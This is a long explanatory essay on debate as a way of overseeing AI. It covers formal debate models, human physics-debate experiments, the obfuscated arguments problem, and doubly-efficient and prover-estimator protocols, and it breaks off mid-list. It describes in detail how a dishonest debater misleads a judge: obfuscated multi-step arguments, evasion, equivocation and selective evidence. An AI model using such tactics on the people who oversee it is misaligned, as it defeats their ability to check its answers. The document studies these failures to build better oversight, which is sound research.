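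If the listener is free to decide after hearing the arguments, instead of following a rule fixed in advance, the three-mistake rule can still be an equilibrium. But another equilibrium, which Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, leads to seven mistakes. In it, Alice states the first fact on the list that favours her, and Bob states the next one that favours him. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion about the order of speaking from a different model. It finds that consulting opposed agents publicly, one after the other, is the only minimal protocol that resists collusion and gives everybody the payoff they would get if all the facts were known.

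### Rewarding the side with more to choose from

Two debaters can both fill their time with true evidence even if one has far more of it. Heckett and Conitzer imagine a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have gone along with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist's answer and 8 support the other's, but the politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can easily supply four good ones, so the examples don't help her decide who is right.

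She can still learn which economist had more examples to choose from by adding an arbitrary requirement. If she announces that she will be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some. In a more systematic version, she publishes a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples, and whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. There are 35,960 ways to pick four examples out of 32, but only 70 ways to pick four out of 8, so the economist with fewer examples wins only about once in 515 debates.

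Random rankings work even if the economists don't know each other's examples, and the chance of error shrinks in proportion to the ratio between their numbers of options. If they know each other's examples, Heckett and Conitzer have a different method whose error shrinks faster than any fixed power of that ratio. Finding a perfect rule is much harder, since even deciding whether one exists for a given problem is NP-complete.

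All this assumes that the right side has more arguments, which isn't always true. If a shop claims to have a receipt for each of its ten sales, one missing receipt refutes the claim, even if the shop can produce the other nine.

### Kovařík and Carey's debate game

Kovařík and Carey present a general model for asking whether a given debate leads to the truth. Both debaters see a question and everything about a randomly chosen world. They choose their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing until the rules end the debate. The judge makes one check on the world and divides a zero-sum reward between the debaters. The outcome is the answer given by the debater with the larger reward, and its distance from the truth is the *debate error*.

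A debate is *ε-truth-promoting* if the error is at most ε in every possible world and under every Nash equilibrium. It is truth-promoting if ε is zero. This definition is demanding, since a debate fails it if even one equilibrium leads to a wrong answer in one unusual world. A weaker version averages the error over the worlds, weighted by their probability.

Kovařík and Carey study a simple case called feature debate. A world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1, and it depends on some of the features. In each round, each debater reveals one new feature, and chance decides who goes first. After N rounds the judge has seen 2N features. The judge then estimates the answer by averaging it over all the worlds that fit those features, weighted by how likely each world was at the start. Each debater's reward is the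 distance between this estimate and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between the estimate and their own answer. For example, if the estimate is 0.7, Alice answered 0.8 and Bob answered 0.4, then Alice gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and Bob loses 0.2.

After both debaters answer, the one with the higher answer tries to push the estimate up and the other tries to push it down. Speaking last can only help, because the last speaker knows everything the opponent has revealed. Suppose that with best play on both sides, the estimate ends at 0.3 if the debater pushing down speaks last and at 0.7 if the one pushing up does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those from 0.3 to 0.7. If Alice answers 0.9 and Bob answers 0.6, she loses by 0.1 if she speaks last and by 0.3 if Bob does.

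This result shows that the reward encourages debaters to predict the judge's final estimate. They answer truthfully only if the debate brings that estimate to the truth.

Debate always promotes truth if it has enough rounds. An N-round feature debate is truth-promoting for any question that depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. The limit is N, even though the judge hears 2N features in total, because a losing debater will not help reveal the relevant ones. With N + 1 relevant features, the guarantee disappears and the error can be as large as possible.

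### Three ways to lose with the truth

Kovařík and Carey call a question *unfair* when one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose a shop made ten large sales and Alice says, correctly, that it has a receipt for every one. The judge initially gives each receipt a 1/2 chance of existing, independently of the others. Over five rounds, Alice shows five receipts and Bob reveals five true facts unrelated to receipts. The judge now puts the chance that the other five all exist at (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If the question is yes or no, Bob's false "no" wins. If the debaters may answer with any number between 0 and 1, both do best to say 1/32, even though the correct answer is 1.

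More rounds help Alice, though slowly at first. The judge's belief reaches 1/8 with seven rounds, 1/2 with nine and 1 with ten. Kovařík and Carey use a different example to get the largest possible error with only one feature missing. Its features can take any value between 0 and 1, and the claim is true only if each relevant feature equals exactly 1. The judge assigns probability 0 to any exact value, so the belief stays at 0 until Alice has shown the last relevant feature.

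A second kind of question makes debates *unstable*. Suppose the judge asks whether the number of large sales with receipts is odd (an exclusive-or function). Even after Alice has shown nine receipts, the tenth is as likely to exist as not, and it decides the answer. So the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until somebody reveals the last fact. In a debate of nine rounds, the side that this fact would hurt withholds it, and both debaters do best to answer 1/2. Since the truth is either 0 or 1, the error is 1/2 in every world.

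The judge's belief can also swing wildly. Suppose the judge thinks each receipt has only a 1% chance of existing, but all ten exist. The judge initially gives "odd" a probability of 9%. One receipt raises this to 92%, a second lowers it to 7%, and a third raises it to 93%. The judge is confident every time because another receipt always seems unlikely. In a debate of three rounds, the last speaker therefore wins, either by showing one more receipt, which reverses the verdict, or by mentioning something irrelevant, which leaves it unchanged.

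The third failure is *distracting evidence*. Suppose a question depends on three facts and the debate has five rounds, so Alice has two turns to spare. Bob reveals that one of the sales is stamped "void". Such stamps are extremely rare, but the shop also has an equally rare letter that cancels this one. On its own, the stamp would convince the judge that the sale never happened, so Alice has to use a turn to show the letter. If Bob has three such stamps, she needs six turns and has only five. If each stamp takes two letters to explain, Bob needs only two stamps to make her run out of turns.

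Bob's stamps don't contradict the guarantee for N rounds, because the answer now depends on the stamps and letters as well as the original three facts. Alice knows how to answer every distraction and lacks only the time. This differs from an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

### The last word as a warning sign

If both debaters give answers from the optimal interval, whoever speaks last wins exactly the distance between the two answers. Suppose the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, Alice answers 0.6, and Bob answers 0.4. The estimate ends at 0.7 if Alice speaks last and at 0.3 if Bob does, and the last speaker wins 0.2 in either case.

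Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting bad debates by running the same debate in both orders. If the rewards differ a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting, because an optimal interval of width δ contains answers that are wrong by at least δ/2, wherever the truth lies. The designer can run this test without knowing the true answer. In the debate where the judge's belief keeps swinging, for example, the optimal interval covers nearly every possible answer, and reversing the order would show this immediately.

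Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The five-round debate about ten receipts passes, because the judge ends at 1/32 whoever speaks last, but that answer is almost completely wrong. The exclusive-or question with even chances also passes, because the belief stays at 1/2 in either order. Real debates add a complication, because an early argument can frame the issue and give the first speaker an advantage.

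### Questions that suit short debates

The guarantee for N rounds has to cover every question, however awkward. Kovařík and Carey get more useful results for two narrower classes.

In one class of questions, each fact is a separate piece of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. More precisely, the facts are independent of each other once the answer is known, so each one multiplies the odds of "yes" by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard. Kovařík and Carey use logarithms, which turn the factors into weights that add up. For these questions, each debater's best strategy is to present their strongest evidence, the order of speaking makes no difference, and there is only one optimal answer.

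That answer can still be badly wrong if one side's evidence comes in many small pieces. Suppose the odds start even, Alice has ten facts that each double the odds of "yes", and Bob has two that each divide them by eight. All twelve facts together put the odds at 16 to 1 in favour of "yes". But after two rounds, Alice has multiplied the odds by 4 and Bob has divided them by 64, so they stand at 16 to 1 against. The judge will not lean towards "yes" until the seventh round.

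If debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can tell when a verdict is unsafe, because no later fact can be stronger than the one before it. Suppose the judge knows that there are twelve relevant facts and has heard four. If Alice's latest fact doubled the odds, the eight missing facts could at most multiply them by 2⁸ = 256, which would turn 16 to 1 against into 16 to 1 in favour. By the same reasoning, the judge can stop early once the debater who is behind could no longer change the outcome even if all their remaining arguments were as strong as the last.

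In the other class, some features matter less than others. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, the third by at most 1/8, and so on. Each argument now reveals only one binary digit of one feature, so the judge learns a feature's value roughly at first and then more precisely. A debater who wants the judge's estimate to be accurate starts with the first digit of feature 1. The debater then reveals the second digit of feature 1 and the first digit of feature 2, then one further digit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After 1 + 2 + … + n rounds, the judge's estimate is off by at most (n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, whatever the opponent reveals. The error is below 0.19 after 10 rounds and below 0.006 after 55, even if the question depends on infinitely many features.

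The ten receipts are the opposite extreme, because a single missing receipt changes the answer completely. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real questions have independent evidence or details that matter less and less. Someone designing a debate would need to know that before relying on either guarantee.

### A judge who takes the evidence at face value

Feature debates simplify real ones by assuming that both debaters know everything and that the judge, unlike real judges, starts with the right probabilities and updates them without error. The most important simplification is that the judge ignores the possibility that the debaters selected their evidence strategically, which Kovařík and Carey say in a footnote.

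This assumption causes much of the trouble with the receipts. A more suspicious judge would notice that Bob talked about irrelevant matters when he could have won by pointing to one missing receipt. Since Bob knows all the facts and wants to win, the judge would conclude that probably no receipt is missing. The shop's buyer drew the same kind of conclusion from Alice's silence about her sales. With a judge like this, Alice wins after showing five receipts, and perhaps after showing none. The designer can also write the inference into the rules by making Bob lose unless he identifies a missing receipt. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule that makes no mistakes uses the same idea. The inference fails if Bob doesn't know which receipts exist, because he might then stay silent even when one is missing.

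People allow for selection, but not enough. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, a sender saw N pieces of evidence about a hidden state and could show a receiver at most K of them. The sender wanted the receiver to guess high, and the receiver wanted to guess correctly. K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50. Receivers became more sceptical as the sender had more evidence to choose from, but their guesses were too high in every version. They made errors of similar size whether the sender had selected favourable evidence or concealed unfavourable evidence. Selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was far more common.

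The experiment had no opponent to correct the receivers, so it may overstate the harm that selecting evidence would do in a debate. But it may also understate that harm, because a minority of senders avoided showing evidence that looked good when they knew the state was bad, and a debater trained only to win has no reason to hold back.

Even a perfectly rational receiver learns little if the sender has a very large amount of evidence to choose from. In the model that Farina and colleagues tested, increasing N with K fixed can at first help the receiver, because it gives the sender more ways to convey the truth. But as N becomes very large, what the receiver learns shrinks to nothing, because a sender with enough evidence can always find K impressive pieces. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) assumes, like Kovařík and Carey, that the receiver ignores selection entirely.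 It describes this as a limiting case that experiments motivate but do not establish in detail.

Debate rules could let each side accuse the other of withholding evidence. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi study a court in which each party can question the other to show that it withheld relevant evidence, and find that this makes the court's decisions worse without appropriate safeguards. Holland and colleagues showed that even a correct verdict does not determine what else a truthful transcript conveys to the judge.

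Suspicion also can't resolve the exclusive-or question if the debate is too short. It works in a nine-round debate, because once Alice has shown nine receipts, Bob could reveal whether the tenth exists, and would do so if that helped him. But in a three-round debate the debaters can reveal only six of the ten facts between them, so the judge can conclude nothing from their failure to reveal the rest.

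Alice could solve the problem by stating, for each of the ten sales, whether it has a receipt. Bob could then pick an entry he says is false, and the judge could look it up. Feature debate doesn't allow this, because debaters can state only one true fact at a time. Kovařík and Carey consider broader claims an especially promising extension of their model. Such claims would let Alice make a case she has no time to prove, but they would also make Bob's job harder, because he would have to find the false entry.

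## Arguments too costly to refute

If Alice can make many claims at once, Bob has to find the false one. The PSPACE theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he can always find it. Real debaters have limits, and experiments with people showed how a liar can exploit those limits.

*Writeup* (2020) describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The problems, from the book *Thinking Physics*, need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes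 with the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage rather than a slight edge.

### Repairing the rules

At first the debaters took turns writing short statements. These debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them, because the liar could evade questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The liar pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and changed the subject with a new question.

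The team therefore gave debates a fixed structure. Both sides state a few short claims at the same time and then object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge then only has to decide a narrow question, as in the ledger game.

Narrow claims made ambiguity a bigger problem. One liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, its displacement increases, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The liar could use the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the second to defend the claim that an increase makes the water spill.

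Cross-examination fixed this. A copy of the liar has to say what "the iceberg" means without knowing which half is under attack, and either meaning makes one half false. In one version of the rules for human debaters, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed claim takes the copy's place.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list several further repairs from 2020:

| Problem | Rule change |
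|---|---|
| True claims can add up to a misleading argument | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| It can be unclear whether a claim counts as true | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| A liar can return to the same question forever | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Winner-takes-all verdicts reward overconfidence | Debaters maximise a score for accurate probabilities |
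| Two claims can each be plausible but cannot both be true | Each answer assumes that the opponent's earlier answers are right |

The change to scoring matters even in simple cases. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the liar wins 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic score, the liar gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater each of those times but loses 5.3 points each of the other two times, so the liar ends up well behind.

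The team also screened its judges, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would reason well but still need the debaters' help.

### A flaw that neither side can find

All these repairs assume that the honest side knows which claim to attack. Barnes found that it may not know when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the liar could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water should squirt further. As the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not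 find the mistake.

The liar gives a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody is known to have factored. Bob says, correctly, that it is not prime, and he can prove this with a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. Alice says that it is prime. In a slightly tidied version, her argument is:

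1. No number from 2 up to some number X divides it.
2. No number between X and its square root divides it.

Together these claims would make the number prime, so Bob knows that one of them is false. But Alice has chosen X so that both seem equally likely, and Bob has to guess which range contains a factor. If he could reliably tell, he could find the factor by repeated halving. Alice then splits the disputed range in the same way, and after about a thousand rounds the judge tests a single candidate, which almost certainly does not divide RSA-2048. Alice wins although she knows no more about the factors than Bob does.

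Barnes and Christiano also give a purely logical method that can defend any false claim. To defend P, Alice picks a statement Q that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. If Q, then P.
2. If "if Q, then P" is true, then P.

Together, these two claims imply P. A statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if Q is true and the second if Q is false. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new Q. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and nobody who is unsure about the Qs can tell which.

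A judge might well be suspicious of such odd claims, so in ordinary debates the liar uses more natural ones. Each sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the liar's answer. It should be likely to be true if that answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this method worked for every physics question they were studying.

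The people who built the arguments had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the problem may be smaller than it looked to them. But an expert who suspects a flaw also has to explain it to the judge.

### Why "I cannot find the flaw" settles nothing

Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,024 steps, and Bob says that at least one is false but he cannot tell which. The rules have to specify the outcome. If Bob loses, Alice can defeat a truthful Bob with an obfuscated argument. If Bob wins, a lying Bob can defeat any long, honest argument by saying the same thing. If the result is a draw, a liar who would otherwise lose can always force a draw.

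The judge can hardly tell the two cases apart. Every step in the honest argument is true, and so are 1,023 of the 1,024 steps in the obfuscated one. If the judge considers both equally likely, checks one step at random and finds it true, the probability that the argument is honest rises from 50% to only 50.02%. To have a 90% chance of catching the one false step, the judge would have to check 922 steps.

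Sometimes the honest debater can show that one argument deserves more trust than the other. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could explain that his test is easy to check, while finding factors is famously hard. Alice's failure to find a flaw in his proof is then much stronger evidence than his failure to find one in hers. Barnes and Christiano agree that this example would probably not cause trouble in a real debate.

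In physics debates, the honest side could less easily point to length as a sign of a bad argument, because honest arguments were long too. Two that were less than half written already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may sense that an approach will get messy, but a layperson cannot check that feeling step by step. Experts can be justifiably confident of many more answers than they can prove step by step to a layperson.

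A judge can trust an argument that nobody has refuted only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. If the conclusion of a 1,024-step argument could be false only when at least 100 steps were false, checking 23 steps at random would have a 90% chance of finding a false step.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, meaning those for which somebody can write out a polynomial-length proof that a randomised polynomial-time procedure can check. This is a severe restriction, because the earlier theorems covered PSPACE and NEXP, where an argument might be exponentially long. Debaters who can write out their whole arguments can still quote and attack each other's steps, but they can no longer establish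 that a vast argument is true by exploring a small part of it.

### One honest server is enough

Even within this limit, checking an argument could take far more human time than anyone has. Research on cloud computing had already suggested how to reduce the work. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client too weak to run a program, who gives it to two or more servers. Its model, refereed delegation of computation, guarantees the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

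The journal article *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives a protocol for any efficiently computable function. If servers disagree about the result, they narrow their dispute to one step, which the client checks. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the program's length. Cryptographic fingerprints stop a server from changing its record of the computation, so the protocol is secure only against servers that lack the computing power to forge a fingerprint. The team built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on real cloud servers.

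The client can check a step of a program mechanically, but many steps that matter in AI supervision require human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues included such steps in their 2023 model of doubly-efficient debate, which treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict what people would say, and the judge asks real people. Only the judge's questions count towards the human effort required.

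In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. As in the circuit debate, Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that one. If there are T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, little more than solving the problem directly. The judge consults human judgment at most once, however large T is. A judge could supervise the drafting of a long contract this way by ruling on a small part of it.

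Unlimited computing power does not help the liar. If Alice claims a false result, at least one of her steps must be false, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. In this setting, lying is provably harder than refuting a lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted two competing debaters because the main theorems about a single prover fail when a computation can consult a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) later extended doubly-efficient proofs with one prover to these computations, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

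### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, leave out any with clear flaws in their methods, and analyse the rest. People will disagree about which studies have clear flaws. In the model, each judgment is therefore the answer of a randomly chosen person, so the computation can give different results on different runs.

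Alice claims that the computation leads to "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3. The protocol is for problems where this probability is either above 2/3 or below 1/3. For each step of the computation:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer at this step is "yes". Suppose she says that a randomly chosen person has a 0.75 chance of finding a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. The two random numbers from the debaters' copies settle the answer. If they are 0.62 and 0.53, the fractional part of their sum is 0.15. Since this is no larger than 0.75, the answer at this step is "yes", and Alice leaves the study out.
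3. Bob compares Alice's 0.75 with his own estimate. He can either let the debate continue or stop it and dispute her figure.
4. If he stops it, the judge asks many people whether this study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 0.75, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step decides it. The judge samples opinion about one step at most.

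If Bob falsely objects to an honest Alice's figure, the judge's sample will support her at least 49 times in 50. If one of Alice's figures is far off, an honest Bob will almost certainly notice, and the sample will then very probably support him. Overall, a true claim wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever Bob does, and a false claim wins with a probability of at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. If the debaters repeat the debate 101 times, the majority verdict will be right about 98% of the time.

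### How much small errors may matter

Alice can still make each figure wrong by an amount too small for Bob to detect. In a long computation, such errors could add up to a false result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this by requiring the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if every answer probability changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than K times δ.

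Suppose a computation collects 1,000 people's answers to a yes-or-no question and outputs one at random. If each person's probability of saying "yes" rises by 0.001, the probability that the output is "yes" also rises by 0.001, so K is about 1.

Now suppose the computation reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If each answer has a 0.001 chance of being wrong instead of being certain, the result will be wrong 43% of the time. The error has grown from 0.001 to 0.43, so K must be more than 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare an average with an exclusive-or for the same reason. They consider it almost meaningless to ask for a result that one person's mistake can reverse.

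The judge rejects Alice's figure if it differs from the sample by 1/(600K) or more, so the protocol becomes stricter as K grows. When K is 1, her 0.75 must match the share of people who say "yes" to within about a sixth of a percentage point. Errors that an honest Bob does not catch then change the probability of a final "yes" by less than 1/150 in total. Adding the 1/3 chance of a "yes" that a false claim might have anyway, and 6% for unlucky samples, gives the promised limit of 2/5.

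The number of human judgments does not depend on the length of the computation, but it can be very large. With the constants in the proof, the judge needs a sample of about 20 million answers when K is 1. Better constants would reduce this (a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones), but measuring divided opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point would still take hundreds of thousands of answers.

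The sample also grows with the square of K. For the odd-or-even question, it would contain trillions of answers, although the computation itself uses answers from only 1,000 people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

### What the honest side must be able to write out

The guarantee covers only problems for which the honest side can carry out a computation whose steps people could judge. If the task is to find something, such as a research plan, Alice must first write out the plan and a justification for it, and the debate then checks both. The honest side must also predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether less accurate predictions would be enough.

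These requirements defeat Alice's argument about RSA-2048, because both sides have to argue about an agreed computation, such as the standard test for primes, and Bob can run that test himself. But the requirements also keep debate within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. Doubly-efficient debate handles problems in MA, with human judgments added, and makes them much less work to check, but it does not cover the exponentially long arguments of the original proposal.

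A written-out argument can be too long even if it is not exponentially long. The follow-up *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an AI system that learned a shortcut during training and solves a problem in a few steps that people cannot judge. An equivalent argument in steps that people can judge might be about as long as the system's entire training data.

Debaters could keep an argument short enough to check by explaining only the step in dispute. Suppose Alice's solution takes 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and explaining each one takes 1,000 steps that people can judge. The full explanation would have a million steps. If Alice instead writes out her 1,000 steps and explains only the one Bob picks, the total is 2,000.

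This attempt to shorten the argument fails if Alice can include questions that neither debater can answer. She can then make up 1,000 answers, exactly one of which is false, without knowing which one. Bob knows that her conclusion is wrong but cannot tell which answer to dispute, so he would have to check the explanations of all 1,000, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again.

As a defence, Bob could test whether Alice can solve problems of the kind her argument depends on. For example, he could choose two large primes, give her their product, and ask which range contains the smaller prime. If she cannot answer, the judge has reason to distrust her claims about the factors of RSA-2048. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports that this works in some cases and fails in others. Bob must be able to invent a similar problem whose answer he secretly knows, and it is hard to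 see how he would do that for a puzzle about icebergs. Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol with the Stackelberg guarantee, does not use such test problems.

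## Rules that penalise fragile arguments

In prover-estimator debate, Bob says how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, without having to find the flaw in it. Alice then has to find a flaw in his probabilities. If neither of them knows where her argument goes wrong, Bob can admit that without penalty.

### Making the liar find the mistake

Alice, the prover, starts by answering a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states a probability that the answer is "yes". In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), they then repeat four moves:

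1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, which may depend on whether the earlier sub-claims are true.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says that Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. That sub-claim becomes the current claim.

Alice scores when Bob contradicts himself in the way she predicted. Suppose he gives a sub-claim a probability of 50%, and she says this is too low. She splits the sub-claim, and his probabilities for its parts imply a probability of 80% for the whole, so Alice gains 0.3 points. If they had implied 40%, she would have lost 0.1. In the last round, a person decides whether the current claim is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between that verdict and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she got the direction right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Each round counts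 for more than the one before, by a fixed factor.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 100 sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to attack one of them, and he would almost always attack a true one. Under these rules, he gives each a probability of 99%. Suppose Alice then picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, and a person judges that sub-claim directly. She is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time. The remaining time, she has picked the false one and loses 0.99. Her average gain is zero, and saying "too high" does no better.

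Bob can give every sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and still maintain that Alice's answer is certainly false, because his probability for one sub-claim can depend on whether the others are true. He can say that if the first 99 are true, the last one must be false. In the debate about RSA-2048, he would give each of Alice's two ranges a 50% chance of containing no factor, and say that if one contains no factor, the other must contain one. To prove him wrong, Alice would have to know which range contains the factor.

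*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares Bob to someone reviewing a program whose author put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the author can say where.

The general theorem is that for any fixed strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, whose probabilities she cannot on average tell from the truth. The proof constructs Bob by starting with every combination of answers equally likely, then adjusting his probabilities whenever Alice could tell them from the true answers. Only a limited number of adjustments are needed before she no longer can.

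Nobody could build Bob this way, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which only exponential computing power could supply. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how training would find him. Bob also needs a probability for every combination of answers in a round. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰, so the theorem covers only debates with a few sub-claims per round, which excludes my example of 100.

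Bob must also know what Alice knows. In a reply to a reader, Irving said that we should not expect the guarantee to hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model, since she could then use arguments that Bob cannot counter.

### How an honest argument can fail

Suppose Alice's answer is true and Bob says it is false. If he keeps lying until the last round, the person contradicts him. If he switches to accurate probabilities earlier, his new figure differs from his previous one, and Alice gains because she predicted the direction of the change. Later rounds count for more so that this gain outweighs her earlier losses.

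Bob can escape by spreading his lie across many sub-claims. Suppose Alice's true answer depends on 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob gives each a probability of 99% and insists that exactly one is false. His figures are consistent, and each is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice can gain only 0.01 by disputing one. An honest Bob replies to an obfuscated argument in exactly the same way.

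Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest Alice has a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for every sub-claim is off by at most some small amount ε, the probability that these figures imply for the main claim is off by at most ρ times ε. In the example ρ is 100, because errors of 0.01 on each sub-claim are enough to turn a certain "true" into a certain "false". (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses this definition.)

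The faster the rewards grow from round to round, the more unstable an argument the rules can allow. In the corrected proof, the rewards grow by a factor of ρ per round. After d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. With three rounds of splitting, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only one hundred-millionth if ρ is 100. Setting ρ high enough to allow very unstable arguments would therefore make the reward for telling the truth too small for training to detect.

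Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety", because the proof that Bob can keep a liar's reward low does not assume that the liar's argument is stable. So if a true answer has no stable argument, Alice may be unable to earn the honest reward, but she cannot earn it by lying either. The designer can compare her average reward with the level that honest answers should reach, and distrust her if her average is lower.

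This is safe only if the designer makes that comparison and acts on it. When no answer earns much, Alice has little incentive to prefer the true one, and the theorem does not justify using her answers anyway.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also suggested producing stable arguments with a method that John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For each claim that people will judge, Alice provides many independent pieces of evidence, and a majority vote among them settles the claim. Safety then depends on the assumption that the evidence is independent, which the protocol cannot check. If ten articles rely on the same faulty study, for example, they can all support the same false claim.

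### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, Barnes said she was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She explained that the difficulty had always been telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and delicate. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, but prover-estimator debate still rejects the honest arguments too, so in her view it does not solve the examples that first revealed the problem. She noted that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every one of its steps.

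Irving agreed with her. The article had said that the result leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, who has also worked with Irving on debate, disagreed slightly. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that such arguments cause a problem even if they only stop true answers from winning, without letting false ones win, so the result should be significant news to them.

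Debate rules could always reject every long argument. The 2025 protocol rejects fewer, because it can accept a long argument without examining all of it if the argument is "stable", a term it defines precisely. But it doesn't help with the arguments that Barnes had in mind.

Barnes thinks debate could still work if obfuscation turns out to be rare, or if honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She thinks the honest side in her own physics debates may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also finds it easy to think of counterexamples. One, which she credits to Christiano, is a system that has learned to translate without seeing example translations. It may translate a sentence correctly without having a short argument for the translation.

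The other possibility is a protocol that detects when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician checking a proof that a primality test works can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, however long the full proof is, but has no similar sense of where the factors of RSA-2048 lie. A protocol that could distinguish these situations could accept the argument about the primality test without accepting the one about RSA-2048.

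Irving replied that experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. He hoped to see more debates between people and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. Pfau proposed questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where only the debaters can see the book. A dishonest debater could present a correct proof that the book does not use, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

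### Checking a part at random

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 keeps the ban on delicate arguments but gives Bob a much simpler job:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into her main answer.
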